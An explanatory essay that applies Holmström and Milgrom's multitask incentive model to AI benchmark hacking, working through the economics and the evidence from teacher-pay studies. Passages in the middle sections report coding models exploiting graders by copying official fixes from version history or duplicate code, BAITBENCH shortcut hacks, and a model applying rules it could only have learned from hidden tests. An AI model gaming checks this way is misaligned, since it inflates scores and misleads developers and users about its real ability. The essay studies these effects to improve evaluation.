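# Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model applied to benchmark hacking: does strong training on a score crowd out unmeasured ability?

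## Benchmark scores, training and the problem of several tasks

The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) set out the multitask principal-agent model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. It is a theory of how to pay for a job with several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Its best-known prediction is that tying pay strongly to the measured part can draw effort away from everything else. Companies that build AI models face a similar problem. They train models on tasks that a computer can score and compete on published scores, but much of what people want from a model is never scored.

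Holmström and Milgrom opened with a dispute of the time over whether to pay teachers by their students' test results. Supporters thought the bonus would make teachers work harder. Opponents wanted a flat wage because they thought the bonus would lead teachers to drill the narrow skills on the exam, stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and spend less time on speech and writing. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even when the test is a good measure of what it covers. If the untested part of the job matters enough and competes for the same hours, the best bonus can be zero.

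A coding model can be compared to the teacher because it is commonly graded by running tests on the code it writes. SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems from 2023, takes each problem from a bug report or request that developers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the project's code, and must write a change, called a patch, without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a patch passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. This rule gives no credit for writing readable code or following the project's conventions.

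METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked how much this leaves out. It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review AI-written patches as they would any others. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected patches had bugs that the tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the exact fraction is out of date. The study shows that the tests leave out some aspects of code quality, but it is not evidence that training on tests made those aspects worse. METR describes the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mostly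 an improvement in code quality.

### Terms

Economists call the party who wants the work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. For example, a school board is a principal and a teacher is its agent. Effort is whatever the agent puts into a task. In the central version of the model, effort is a stock of time or attention that the agent can move freely between tasks, so a bonus both makes the agent work harder and shifts effort from some tasks to others.

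Incentive strength is how much the agent's payoff changes per unit of measured performance. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate this with fast food. A hamburger franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales in royalties, which amounts to a commission of at least 90%. The manager of a near-identical restaurant that the chain owns typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Economists call the franchisee's incentives high-powered and the manager's low-powered.

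In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare or train AI models. An unmeasured capability is an ability that matters to the people who want the model but does not affect the score, like the tidiness that METR's maintainers looked for. A benchmark-specific gain is a rise in score that does not carry over to fresh tasks of the same kind. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) uses its title phrase for nearly the same thing, and points out that such gains can appear even if no test question got into the training data, provided the data leans toward the patterns that one evaluation favours.

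### How a laboratory trains a model on a score

Laboratories build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Training on a score happens in this second stage.

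In each round of training, the laboratory gives the model a prompt, such as a bug report, and samples several attempts at it. A grader scores each attempt, often only as pass or fail. An algorithm called an optimiser then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This adjustment is called a gradient update. The process repeats many times with other prompts.

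*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a common variant that compares each attempt with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose three attempts out of eight pass. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each pass counts as +1.29 and each failure as −0.77. If all eight pass, every score equals the average and the group produces no update. The update also acts on whole responses. If the passing attempts happen to be badly commented, the update can make bad commenting more likely, even though commenting wasn't part of the score.

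The policy is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible response to a prompt, and it is what training changes. The reference policy is the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning on the score began. Many training runs include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. In the version that *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) sets out, the optimiser pushes up this quantity:

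average reward − γ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL term takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become and averages it over the responses the model now gives. γ sets the weight of this penalty. Raising a response from 1% to 50% therefore adds far more to the penalty than raising it from 40% to 50%. Halving γ has the same effect on the best attainable policy as doubling the reward, so the size of the reward relative to γ is the closest equivalent in training to incentive strength. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting into exploits of the score, and some recent training runs leave it out.

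### The laboratory as agent and the model as agent

Discussions of benchmarks often confuse two relationships. In one, a laboratory gains users and attention from a high place in a public ranking, and its staff choose what to work on in response. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this in *Leaderboard Incentives*, where each developer receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of its benchmark-specific training. They add that a developer who pursues rank in this way is not necessarily cheating.

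The same problem can arise with measures other than leaderboards. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace their progress by common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A laboratory that kept to a limit on loss alone could put more of its work into reinforcement learning and build much more capable models without changing its measured loss. Although such a limit is a cap rather than a bonus, laboratories would still be choosing where to put their effort in response to a measure that covers only part of their work.

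In the other relation, a training run rewards a model. The reward is a number used in the gradient update, not a payment to the model. An optimiser changes the model's parameters, and the model ordinarily does not weigh one task against another. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) nonetheless applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to this relation, treating the AI system itself as the party that optimises.

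Whether strong rewards crowd out unmeasured ability has a different answer in each. For laboratories the economic argument carries over fairly directly, since an engineer's week or a block of computing time that goes to one project cannot go to another. For a model in training it does not simply follow. An update that helps on the scored tasks may damage an unscored ability, leave it alone or improve it, and only measurement can settle which. (A model that had come to pursue reward deliberately would be a harder case.)

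### Three things people call hacking

Benchmark hacking means raising a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark's designers set out to measure. The term covers a wide range of behaviour. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, puts memorised patterns and rewritten tests at different levels of the same taxonomy. Distinguishing between narrow learning of the tested task, memorised test items and exploits of the grader helps in judging a score.

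Narrow learning is the closest match to a teacher drilling students for an exam, because the model improves at the tested task in the tested format and at little else. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models that developers had trained further on SWE-bench-style problems. All seven had gained between 13 and 33 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of 500 of the problems. The researchers compared them with the original models on four other coding benchmarks, three of which they built from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The further-trained models did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10. One of them, Skywork-SWE, gained 31 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.7 on writing a missing method, but lost 5.6 on repairing a broken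 one. Each result on the new tasks comes from a single attempt per problem, and two of the seven models sometimes ignored the instructions, so the small differences mean little. These limitations don't so easily explain why the models made no consistent gain on such similar tasks.

Pretraining can also narrow a model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports 2025 experiments in which choosing pretraining text to match a single benchmark produced specialized models. For example, text chosen to match WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, hurt results on tests of knowledge. Choosing text to match ten benchmarks together avoided this trade-off.

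It is debatable whether any of this is hacking. A customer who only wants bug reports resolved may be getting exactly the right model. Declines on other kinds of task also don't prove that a gain is specific to the benchmark. Testing that requires new tasks of the same kind. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It ran two recent models on 89 familiar coding tasks, then on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the decline could be because the altered tasks are harder.

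A model can score well on a benchmark without the skill it tests if the questions or answers have got into its training data, by accident or otherwise. Chen and colleagues call this training on the test set, as opposed to training on the test task. Holmström and Milgrom describe a human case in a footnote. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. After answering one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's pretrained model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next four with their official solutions, including a spelling mistake in the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*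 recovered 96% of HumanEval from the model in this way. Marking every leaked question wrong across 20 benchmarks moved the model from first to last of four. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

The line between benchmark hacking and narrow learning is blurry. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trains a model on copies of half a benchmark's items and tests it on both halves. A gain on the unseen half cannot come from recalling those items, but the paper still counts it as shallow if the model does not also improve on related benchmarks.

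Exploiting the grader means getting the score without doing the task. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), coding models looked up the official fix in the project's version history or copied the missing function from a duplicate elsewhere in the files, so the researchers deleted the history and the duplicates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed the final solution as a hack in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate ranged from 16.3% on one family of tasks to 82.5% on another, so opportunity matters a great deal. Prompting the models to avoid strategies that would not generalise lowered the rate by only about six points. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures exploitation more cleanly by using coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only through an exploit.

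Fresh tasks will expose memorised items and much narrow learning, but not necessarily an exploit, because the score stays up if the new tasks have the same flaw in the grader. Suppose a model's score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 40% to 60%. Shibaev and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to tell whether such a rise reflects coding skill that transfers, skill at this one family of tasks, a fit to the benchmark's format, leaked items or some mixture. Developers who train a model on a score still have to decide how strongly to reward it, and readers of the result have to decide what the gain shows.

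## Working out what the multitask model predicts

In a two-task version of the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into teaching basic skills, which the school board can test, and effort t₂ into teaching higher-order thinking, which it can't. Holmström and Milgrom allow any number of tasks and collect the efforts in a vector t, but two are enough to derive the main prediction.

The efforts cost the teacher C(t) and bring the board a benefit B(t), both counted in money. The cost function is convex, which roughly means that extra work becomes more burdensome the more the teacher is already doing. The board may never observe the benefit, but it sees a test result, x = t₁ + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance s². The board pays a fixed salary b plus a₁ for each point of the result, where a₁ is the incentive strength.

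Noise makes the bonus uncertain, and the teacher dislikes uncertainty. In the model this dislike is equivalent to losing ½·r·s²·a₁² of income, where r is the teacher's risk aversion. The teacher's payoff is then

a₁·t₁ + b − C(t) − ½·r·s²·a₁²

The board's payoff is B(t) − a₁·t₁ − b. Adding the two cancels the pay and leaves a joint surplus of

B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·s²·a₁²

The salary b affects only how the two sides share this surplus. The best contract therefore maximizes the surplus, given that the teacher will choose t₁ and t₂ to maximize their own payoff.

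A straight-line bonus keeps the algebra easy, and Holmström and Milgrom had shown in a 1987 paper that it is also the best possible scheme when the agent adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results accumulate. They thought this fitted pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted to stretching the model further than that.

### The best pay rate for one measured task

The teacher keeps adding effort to a task until the next unit costs as much as it pays. For basic skills this means

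a₁ = C₁

where C₁ is the marginal cost of t₁. Higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher works on it until C₂ = 0, the point at which a little more would start to feel like a burden.

If the board raises the pay rate enough to get one more small unit of t₁, the effect on t₂ depends on C₁₂, the amount by which more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. The extra t₁ raises the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking, so the teacher cuts back on it until C₂ is zero again. The cut is C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of t₂ rises with t₂. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and t₂ rises instead.

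For the board, the extra unit brings in B₁, the marginal benefit of basic skills, and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ through the change in t₂. It costs the teacher a₁ in effort, because a₁ = C₁. (The change in t₂ costs the teacher nothing at the margin, because C₂ is zero.) To get the unit, the board also has to raise the pay rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which adds r·s²·a₁ times that amount to the cost of risk. Setting the net benefit equal to these costs and solving for a₁ gives equation 7 of the 1991 paper:

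a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work, adjusted for its effect on the unmeasured work. If the tasks are substitutes, it is smaller than B₁ and shrinks further as the unmeasured work becomes more valuable. If they are complements, it is larger than B₁, so without noise the board should pay more for test results than the basic skills are worth by themselves. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the equation reduces to B₁/(1 + r·s²·C₁₁), the usual answer for a job with one task.

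The denominator lowers the pay rate when the measure is noisy or the teacher is averse to risk. The bracket after r·s² is large when effort hardly responds to pay, so a bonus imposes risk and produces little extra work. This half of the equation is less reliable as a description of real contracts. *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2000) argues that uncertainty and pay for results tend to go together. A firm that knows what its workers should do can assign tasks and monitor them, while a firm that doesn't know lets the workers decide and pays them on output.

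The multitask problem doesn't depend on the noise term. Holmström and Milgrom remark that risk aversion isn't essential. In a footnote, they remove the noise and instead let the agent manipulate the measure, which wastes some resources. They point out that a suitable cost of manipulation yields exactly the same optimal incentives.

The equation depends on how the two kinds of teaching interact in the teacher's costs, not directly on whether the board values them more in combination.

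### A worked example

Suppose the teacher's cost is

C = t₁²/2 + t₂²/2 + k·t₁·t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The last term represents the teacher's satisfaction from working, so effort doesn't start at zero. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and C₁₂ is k. The teacher's two conditions become t₁ + k·t₂ − 1 = a₁ and t₂ + k·t₁ − 1 = 0. Solving them gives t₁ = (1 + a₁ − k)/(1 − k²) and t₂ = 1 − k·t₁.

| Pay rate a₁ | Substitutes (k = 0.5): t₁ and t₂ | Complements (k = −0.5): t₁ and t₂ |
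|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 2.67 and 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 3.33 and 2.67 |

Raising the pay rate from 0 to 1 increases t₁ by 1.33 in both columns, so a board that looked only at the improvement in test results would see the same gain either way. But depending on the sign of k, the bonus has either eliminated the teaching of higher-order thinking or increased it by a third.

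If there is no noise and each unit of effort has a constant value to the board, Equation 7 gives the best pay rate as a₁ = B₁ − k·B₂. When the tasks are substitutes with k = 0.5, and a unit of basic skills and a unit of higher-order thinking are each worth 1, the best pay rate is 0.5. An employer who ignored the second task would pay twice that, a rate of 1. This would produce a joint surplus of 2, the same as a flat wage, compared with 2.17 at the best rate.

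If higher-order thinking is worth 2 per unit, the best pay rate is zero. Each unit of t₁ that the board buys displaces half a unit of t₂, which is worth the same amount, so the board's benefit stays at 2 whatever it pays. A bonus only raises the teacher's cost of effort.

At a value of 3, the equation gives a rate of −0.5, a fine on good test results. The equation assumes some effort on both tasks, but the teacher responds to the fine by giving up basic skills altogether, which puts the example at the edge of where the equation applies. A teacher who could lower the scores without any personal downside would also do so to avoid the fine. Holmström and Milgrom use this possibility to construct cases in which the best rate is zero even for a valuable task that the employer can measure perfectly.

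With complements, the optimal pay rates for the same three values of higher-order thinking are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Noise moves the rates closer to zero without changing their sign. For instance, if r·s² is 1, the rate of 0.5 in the first substitutes case drops to about 0.29.

### When a flat wage is best

Proposition 1, the paper's best-known result, covers the extreme case of substitution between tasks. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate it with a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time. Courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice also matter, but nobody can measure them well enough to write them into a contract.

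The proposition needs three assumptions. The contractor's cost depends only on total hours, so an hour of careful work is as tiring as an hour spent hurrying to meet the deadline. The contractor is content to work h hours without a bonus. And the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor puts no hours into the unmeasured part.

Under a flat wage, the contractor works h hours. Every way of dividing them takes the same effort, so the contractor is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. The homeowner asks for the best division, and the job has a positive value.

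If the contract adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor moves all the hours from careful work to meeting the deadline, because the switch takes no extra effort and earns money. The job is then worth nothing, and the contractor may also work past h hours to earn more of the bonus, which is an added burden. The joint surplus is therefore lower than under the flat wage.

A penalty for finishing on time does no better than a flat wage. The contractor would spend no hours on the deadline, and the homeowner could get the same result under a flat wage just by asking for it, so a flat wage is best.

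This argument doesn't use risk or noise, so the result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can check perfectly whether the deadline was met. Holmström and Milgrom offer it as a reason why bonuses for timely completion are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They concede that the bonuses may plausibly be rare in remodelling because homeowners keep changing the design, which would cancel the bonus clause anyway.

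Setting k to 1 in the worked example gives the same kind of cost function, because the cost then depends only on t₁ + t₂. A pay rate of 0.01 barely changes how the teacher works at k = 0.5, but at k = 1 it moves all effort to the tested task. This jump comes from assuming that effort is perfectly interchangeable, and few jobs fit that assumption exactly. Abrupt changes of some kind may still be common. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) study a different multitask model, which also allows for substitutes and complements, and find that optimal incentive schemes are generally fragile to small changes.

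The argument against strong incentives assumes that the agent would do some work without a bonus. If the contractor would do nothing without one, a flat wage gets the homeowner neither speed nor care, so a bonus for meeting the deadline has no careful work to displace. The homeowner may as well pay for speed if careful work is merely desirable, but if it is essential, no contract of this kind is any use. Strong incentives do harm by displacing good work that the agent would have done anyway. Holmström and Milgrom explain that such work makes no difference to the best contract in models with a single task, so economists could ignore it there.

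If unpaid motivation protects the unmeasured part of the job, an employer can also look for agents who have more of it. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, models a firm that chooses both which manager to hire and how to pay them. The firm does best with a manager whose preferences lean toward whatever it measures poorly, because it can then pay strongly for the rest without the manager neglecting the poorly measured part much. Chaigneau uses this to explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who care about those aims but barely mention them in the pay contract. On this account, a strong incentive on a measured task is sometimes a sign that the employer trusts the agent with the other tasks.

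Holmström and Milgrom also consider ways to protect unmeasured work without changing the bonus for measured work, such as splitting the tasks between two people or forbidding competing activities.

### Measures that respond to the wrong actions

The tested task in equation 7 is worth doing for its own sake, whereas a teacher who hands out the exam answers raises the score without teaching anything. The economist George Baker analyzed such distortion in papers published in 1992 and 2002. In his account, distortion depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the value, and in the same proportions.

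Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets out the mathematics. Let e be the list of the agent's actions. Let d be the list of how much each action adds to the value, and y the list of how much each adds to the measure. If the actions are equally costly and don't interact, an agent with pay rate a chooses e = a·y. The agent's effort therefore points in the direction of the measure, however strong the pay. Baker's index is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

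cos β = (d·y) / (|d|·|y|)

Here d·y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |d| and |y| are the lengths of d and y as vectors. The index is 1 when the measure and the value respond to actions in the same proportions, and 0 when changing actions in the direction that most increases one has no effect on the other. The best pay rate is (d·y)/(y·y + r·s²). Budde shows that the square of the cosine is the share of the ideal surplus that the best contract can reach if the agent doesn't mind risk.

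Suppose one action is useful and the other is useless, so d is (1, 0), and both raise the test score equally, so y is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between d and y is 0.71, and its square is one half. The best pay rate is 0.5. At that rate the agent puts half a unit into each action and the surplus is 0.25. The ideal is a full unit of the useful action alone, which gives a surplus of 0.5. Raising the pay rate increases useful and useless work by equal amounts.

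Budde's own result is that this index can mislead when actions interact in the agent's costs. With the same d and y, suppose that doing more of one action lowers the cost of the other. The ideal now includes some of the useless action, because it helps with the useful one, and the best contract reaches three quarters of the ideal surplus instead of half. So the damage a measure does can't always be calculated from the angle between the value and the measure alone. One also needs the costs, just as one needs C₁₂ in equation 7.

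Baker's account also explains why a high correlation between a measure and what it stands for is weak evidence that the measure is safe to reward. Test scores and later earnings may be correlated across schools because both are higher in richer neighbourhoods, even if drilling pupils for the test doesn't raise their earnings. Similarly, scores on a coding benchmark could track general coding ability across models because both grow with the scale of pretraining, even if training directly on the benchmark raises the score without improving that ability.

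### How the prediction fared in schools

Holmström and Milgrom had only indirect field evidence. They cite studies of the electronic components industry, where some firms sell through employees and others through independent representatives on commission. The best predictor that a firm would use employees was how hard its managers found it to measure each salesperson's sales. That fits a theory in which poor measurement leads to weaker incentives, but it doesn't show that bonuses make people neglect unmeasured work. Testing that requires changing people's pay and observing the effect. Two randomised experiments did this with teachers, and they come close to the example that opens the 1991 paper.

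In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. For two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of these schools, which the researchers chose at random. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. Schools won for their average score, or their improvement, in the government's district exams. The charity gave a very low score to any pupil who missed an exam, to keep teachers from leaving out weak pupils.

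In the second year, the schools in the program were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula for awarding prizes. About two thirds of that lead came from more pupils sitting the exams. The drop-out rate hadn't changed, so teachers had got more of their existing pupils to turn up on the day. Scores on those exams were 0.14 standard deviations higher. The difference was about zero on a separate exam that the charity set, which had no effect on the prizes.

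Teachers' behaviour fits this pattern. Headmasters in the program reported more exam preparation sessions. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework, although three quarters of those interviewed said they had. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer, which suggests that some had learned not to leave blanks. In the year after the prizes stopped, the program schools' lead on the formula disappeared.

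These results match only half of what opponents of test-based pay had feared. The gains were narrow, but Glewwe and colleagues found no decline in anything the program didn't reward. They note that one might have expected a decline if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. The evidence that the gains were narrow is also uncertain. The estimates are too imprecise for the gap between the rewarded and unrewarded exams to be statistically significant, and the two exams had different formats in the second year.

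Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, got a more encouraging result from 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 randomly chosen schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus for the school's progress, and the last 100 had no bonuses. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores, beyond a threshold of 5 points in the first year. The average bonus was around 3% of annual salary.

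After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also 0.11 ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies, which didn't count towards the teachers' bonuses. A gain of 0.22 standard deviations would lift the median pupil past about 9% of the others.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked whether pupils had merely been drilled for the tests. Pupils in bonus schools did better on repeated questions, on questions that hadn't appeared in earlier tests, and on questions that asked for a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form. Outside teams ran the tests to make cheating difficult, and the researchers excluded two cases of cheating they found in the second year. Glewwe and colleagues remain a little sceptical, because some of the unfamiliar questions were still multiple choice and exam technique could help in science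 as easily as in maths.

By the second year, gains in the rewarded subjects averaged 0.28 standard deviations under the bonus for individual teachers, which ties pay more closely to each person's own work, and 0.15 under the group bonus. Stronger incentives did no visible harm, at least over this range.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman gave two reasons for optimism before presenting their results, and these may explain why the unrewarded subjects improved in India and not in Kenya. First, teachers in Indian primary schools do little work by default. An earlier national survey had found a quarter of them absent on any given day and less than half teaching, so a bonus can add to total effort without taking much away from good teaching. Second, exams are so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from ordinary good practice.

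The first reason doesn't explain the difference between the two countries very well, because Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often, and attendance didn't improve in India either. Indian teachers seem to have taught more, or better, when they were present. Glewwe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contrast came from the countries, the exams or the design of the bonuses. They suggest that a weak prize for a whole school might lead teachers to raise scores only in ways that take little effort, whereas a strong bonus for each teacher might make it worthwhile to improve pupils' learning. They also warn that larger rewards could bring more cheating.

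The American results they review are mixed too. A program in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. In Chicago, researchers estimated that 4 to 5% of elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased once the tests had serious consequences.

In the Indian data, Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared pupils who had made the same progress in maths and language, and found that attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to their results in science and social studies. The teachers apparently did nothing special in the unrewarded subjects, and their pupils learned more science because they could read and calculate better.

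Here effort on the rewarded subjects produced some of the science learning directly, whatever happened to the science lessons. A negative k describes a different mechanism, in which the tasks are complementary and the teacher therefore puts more effort into science. The 1991 model allows for the direct effect, because the benefit B can be any increasing function of the two efforts, but the worked example left it out by assuming that each ability depends only on the effort put into it.

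To restore the contribution of measured work to the unmeasured ability, let that ability be t₂ + c·t₁, where c is the amount each unit of measured work adds. Since t₂ = 1 − k·t₁, the unmeasured ability equals 1 + (c − k)·t₁. A higher pay rate raises t₁, so the unmeasured ability rises if c is larger than k and falls if c is smaller. With k = 0.5 and c = 0.8, moving the pay rate from 0 to 1 raises the ability from 1.2 to 1.6, even though the teacher stops working on it directly. With c = 0.2, the ability falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

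The Indian result corresponds to a c above k. The Kenyan result corresponds to a c close to k, which could mean that teachers displaced little and taught little that carried over, or that both effects were larger and cancelled out. Scores in unrewarded subjects can't distinguish these cases, because those scores depend only on the difference between c and k.

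## Testing the prediction on the laboratories that build models

A laboratory that builds AI models resembles the teacher in the ways that matter most for the derivation. Its managers divide limited staff, computing time and training data among abilities, so work on competition mathematics and work on tidier code are substitutes.

Laboratories also gain from their place in public rankings. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists praise, citations, downloads and trust among the rewards for beating the best published score. Usage also correlates with rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares ratings from LM Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, with traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the top-rated one handled 70% of the traffic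 that the researchers could match. Some of this correlation probably arises because people choose good models, whether or not they look at rankings.

A laboratory differs from the teacher in the worked example in two ways that should make crowding out weaker than in the simple model. The teacher earned nothing for higher-order thinking, whereas a laboratory's customers notice some of the abilities that no benchmark scores and can buy elsewhere. A laboratory can also raise funds and hire, so more work on one ability need not mean less on another.

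Researchers can still test the model's prediction that, as rankings come to matter more, scores on public benchmarks should rise faster than ability on fresh tasks. This is a weaker claim than crowding out, because a gap between public and fresh results would show a benchmark-specific gain, like the narrow exam gains in Kenya, but not whether other abilities got worse. Testing that takes controlled training experiments.

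### Fresh twins, later tasks and equal practice

The most direct test is to write a new benchmark as similar as possible to the old one. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their benchmark, GSM1k, had about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty. A model that had learned to solve such problems should do equally well on both sets, while one that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

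Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families showed signs of overfitting. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that many of the leading models showed little overfitting and that every model could solve the new problems. Models with larger drops were also somewhat more likely to reproduce the public problems word for word. The rank correlation was only 0.36, so recall probably explains only part of the drop.

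This was good news about the leading models of 2024, but it doesn't apply to every later model. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recovered 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems, with their answers, from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Marking those problems wrong cut the model's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The same procedure recovered only 0.8% of the problems from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Because models differ so much, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a separate comparison for each one and warns against relying on a pooled average.

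A twin test can't reveal narrow learning that covers the whole type of problem. A model that has practised only school word problems will do as well on new ones as on the originals. Writing the twin is also expensive, and once published, it can leak like the original.

It is easier to use tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended. Mathematics competitions produce new ones every year, but some years are harder than others, so comparisons between years can be misleading. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) gives an example from the AIME, an American school competition. A model with training data up to July 2024 solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025.

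Most of the difference came from problems on which the model never finished its reasoning, so it is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears. When the model did finish, it got every 2025 problem right, compared with 90.3% of the older ones. The sign of memorisation was in the unfinished problems, where it still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older ones and none of the new ones. Unfinished problems made up 38% of the older set, so those answers added about 2.5 points to the score, out of a gap of nearly 22. The paper suggests that the 2025 problems were harder or less familiar. The 2.5 points may still underestimate the effect of memorisation, because partly remembering a problem could also help the model finish it.

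Researchers can also keep an old task and change its details, as with the altered coding tasks that lowered the scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This makes it easier to hold the difficulty steady, and it can expose knowledge that a model should not have. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, grades each task with tests hidden from the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) in which rules found only in those tests appeared in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the original. No hidden rules appeared in the attempts of its predecessor, Kimi K3.

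A repeat of the audit found the same pattern. An automated judge flagged possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on one for Kimi K3. Another task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specified no vocal ranges. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the tests check. Comparing successive models from one laboratory is more informative than comparing models from rival companies, because they probably share more of their training. But the audit can't show how the rules got into the training data, or whether anyone intended it.

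All these methods can miss a laboratory that trains its models heavily on the type of task in a benchmark but avoids the benchmark's own items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed a remedy in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They gave more than 50 models the same additional training on relevant tasks before comparing them. Without this step, newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing power on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. With it, most of the advantage disappeared. The newer models had apparently already trained more on this kind of task, as one would expect if laboratories were directing effort at what the benchmarks test.

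Giving models equal practice doesn't remove memorised answers, and it means training each model further, which outsiders often can't do with commercial ones. The resulting scores also show how good a model could become, whereas customers get the model as it is. A customer who needs school mathematics done has no reason to mark a model down for having practised it. The objection to practice is stronger when little of what a model learns from it carries over to other tasks, as with the seven coding models that Shibaev and colleagues tested.

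### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

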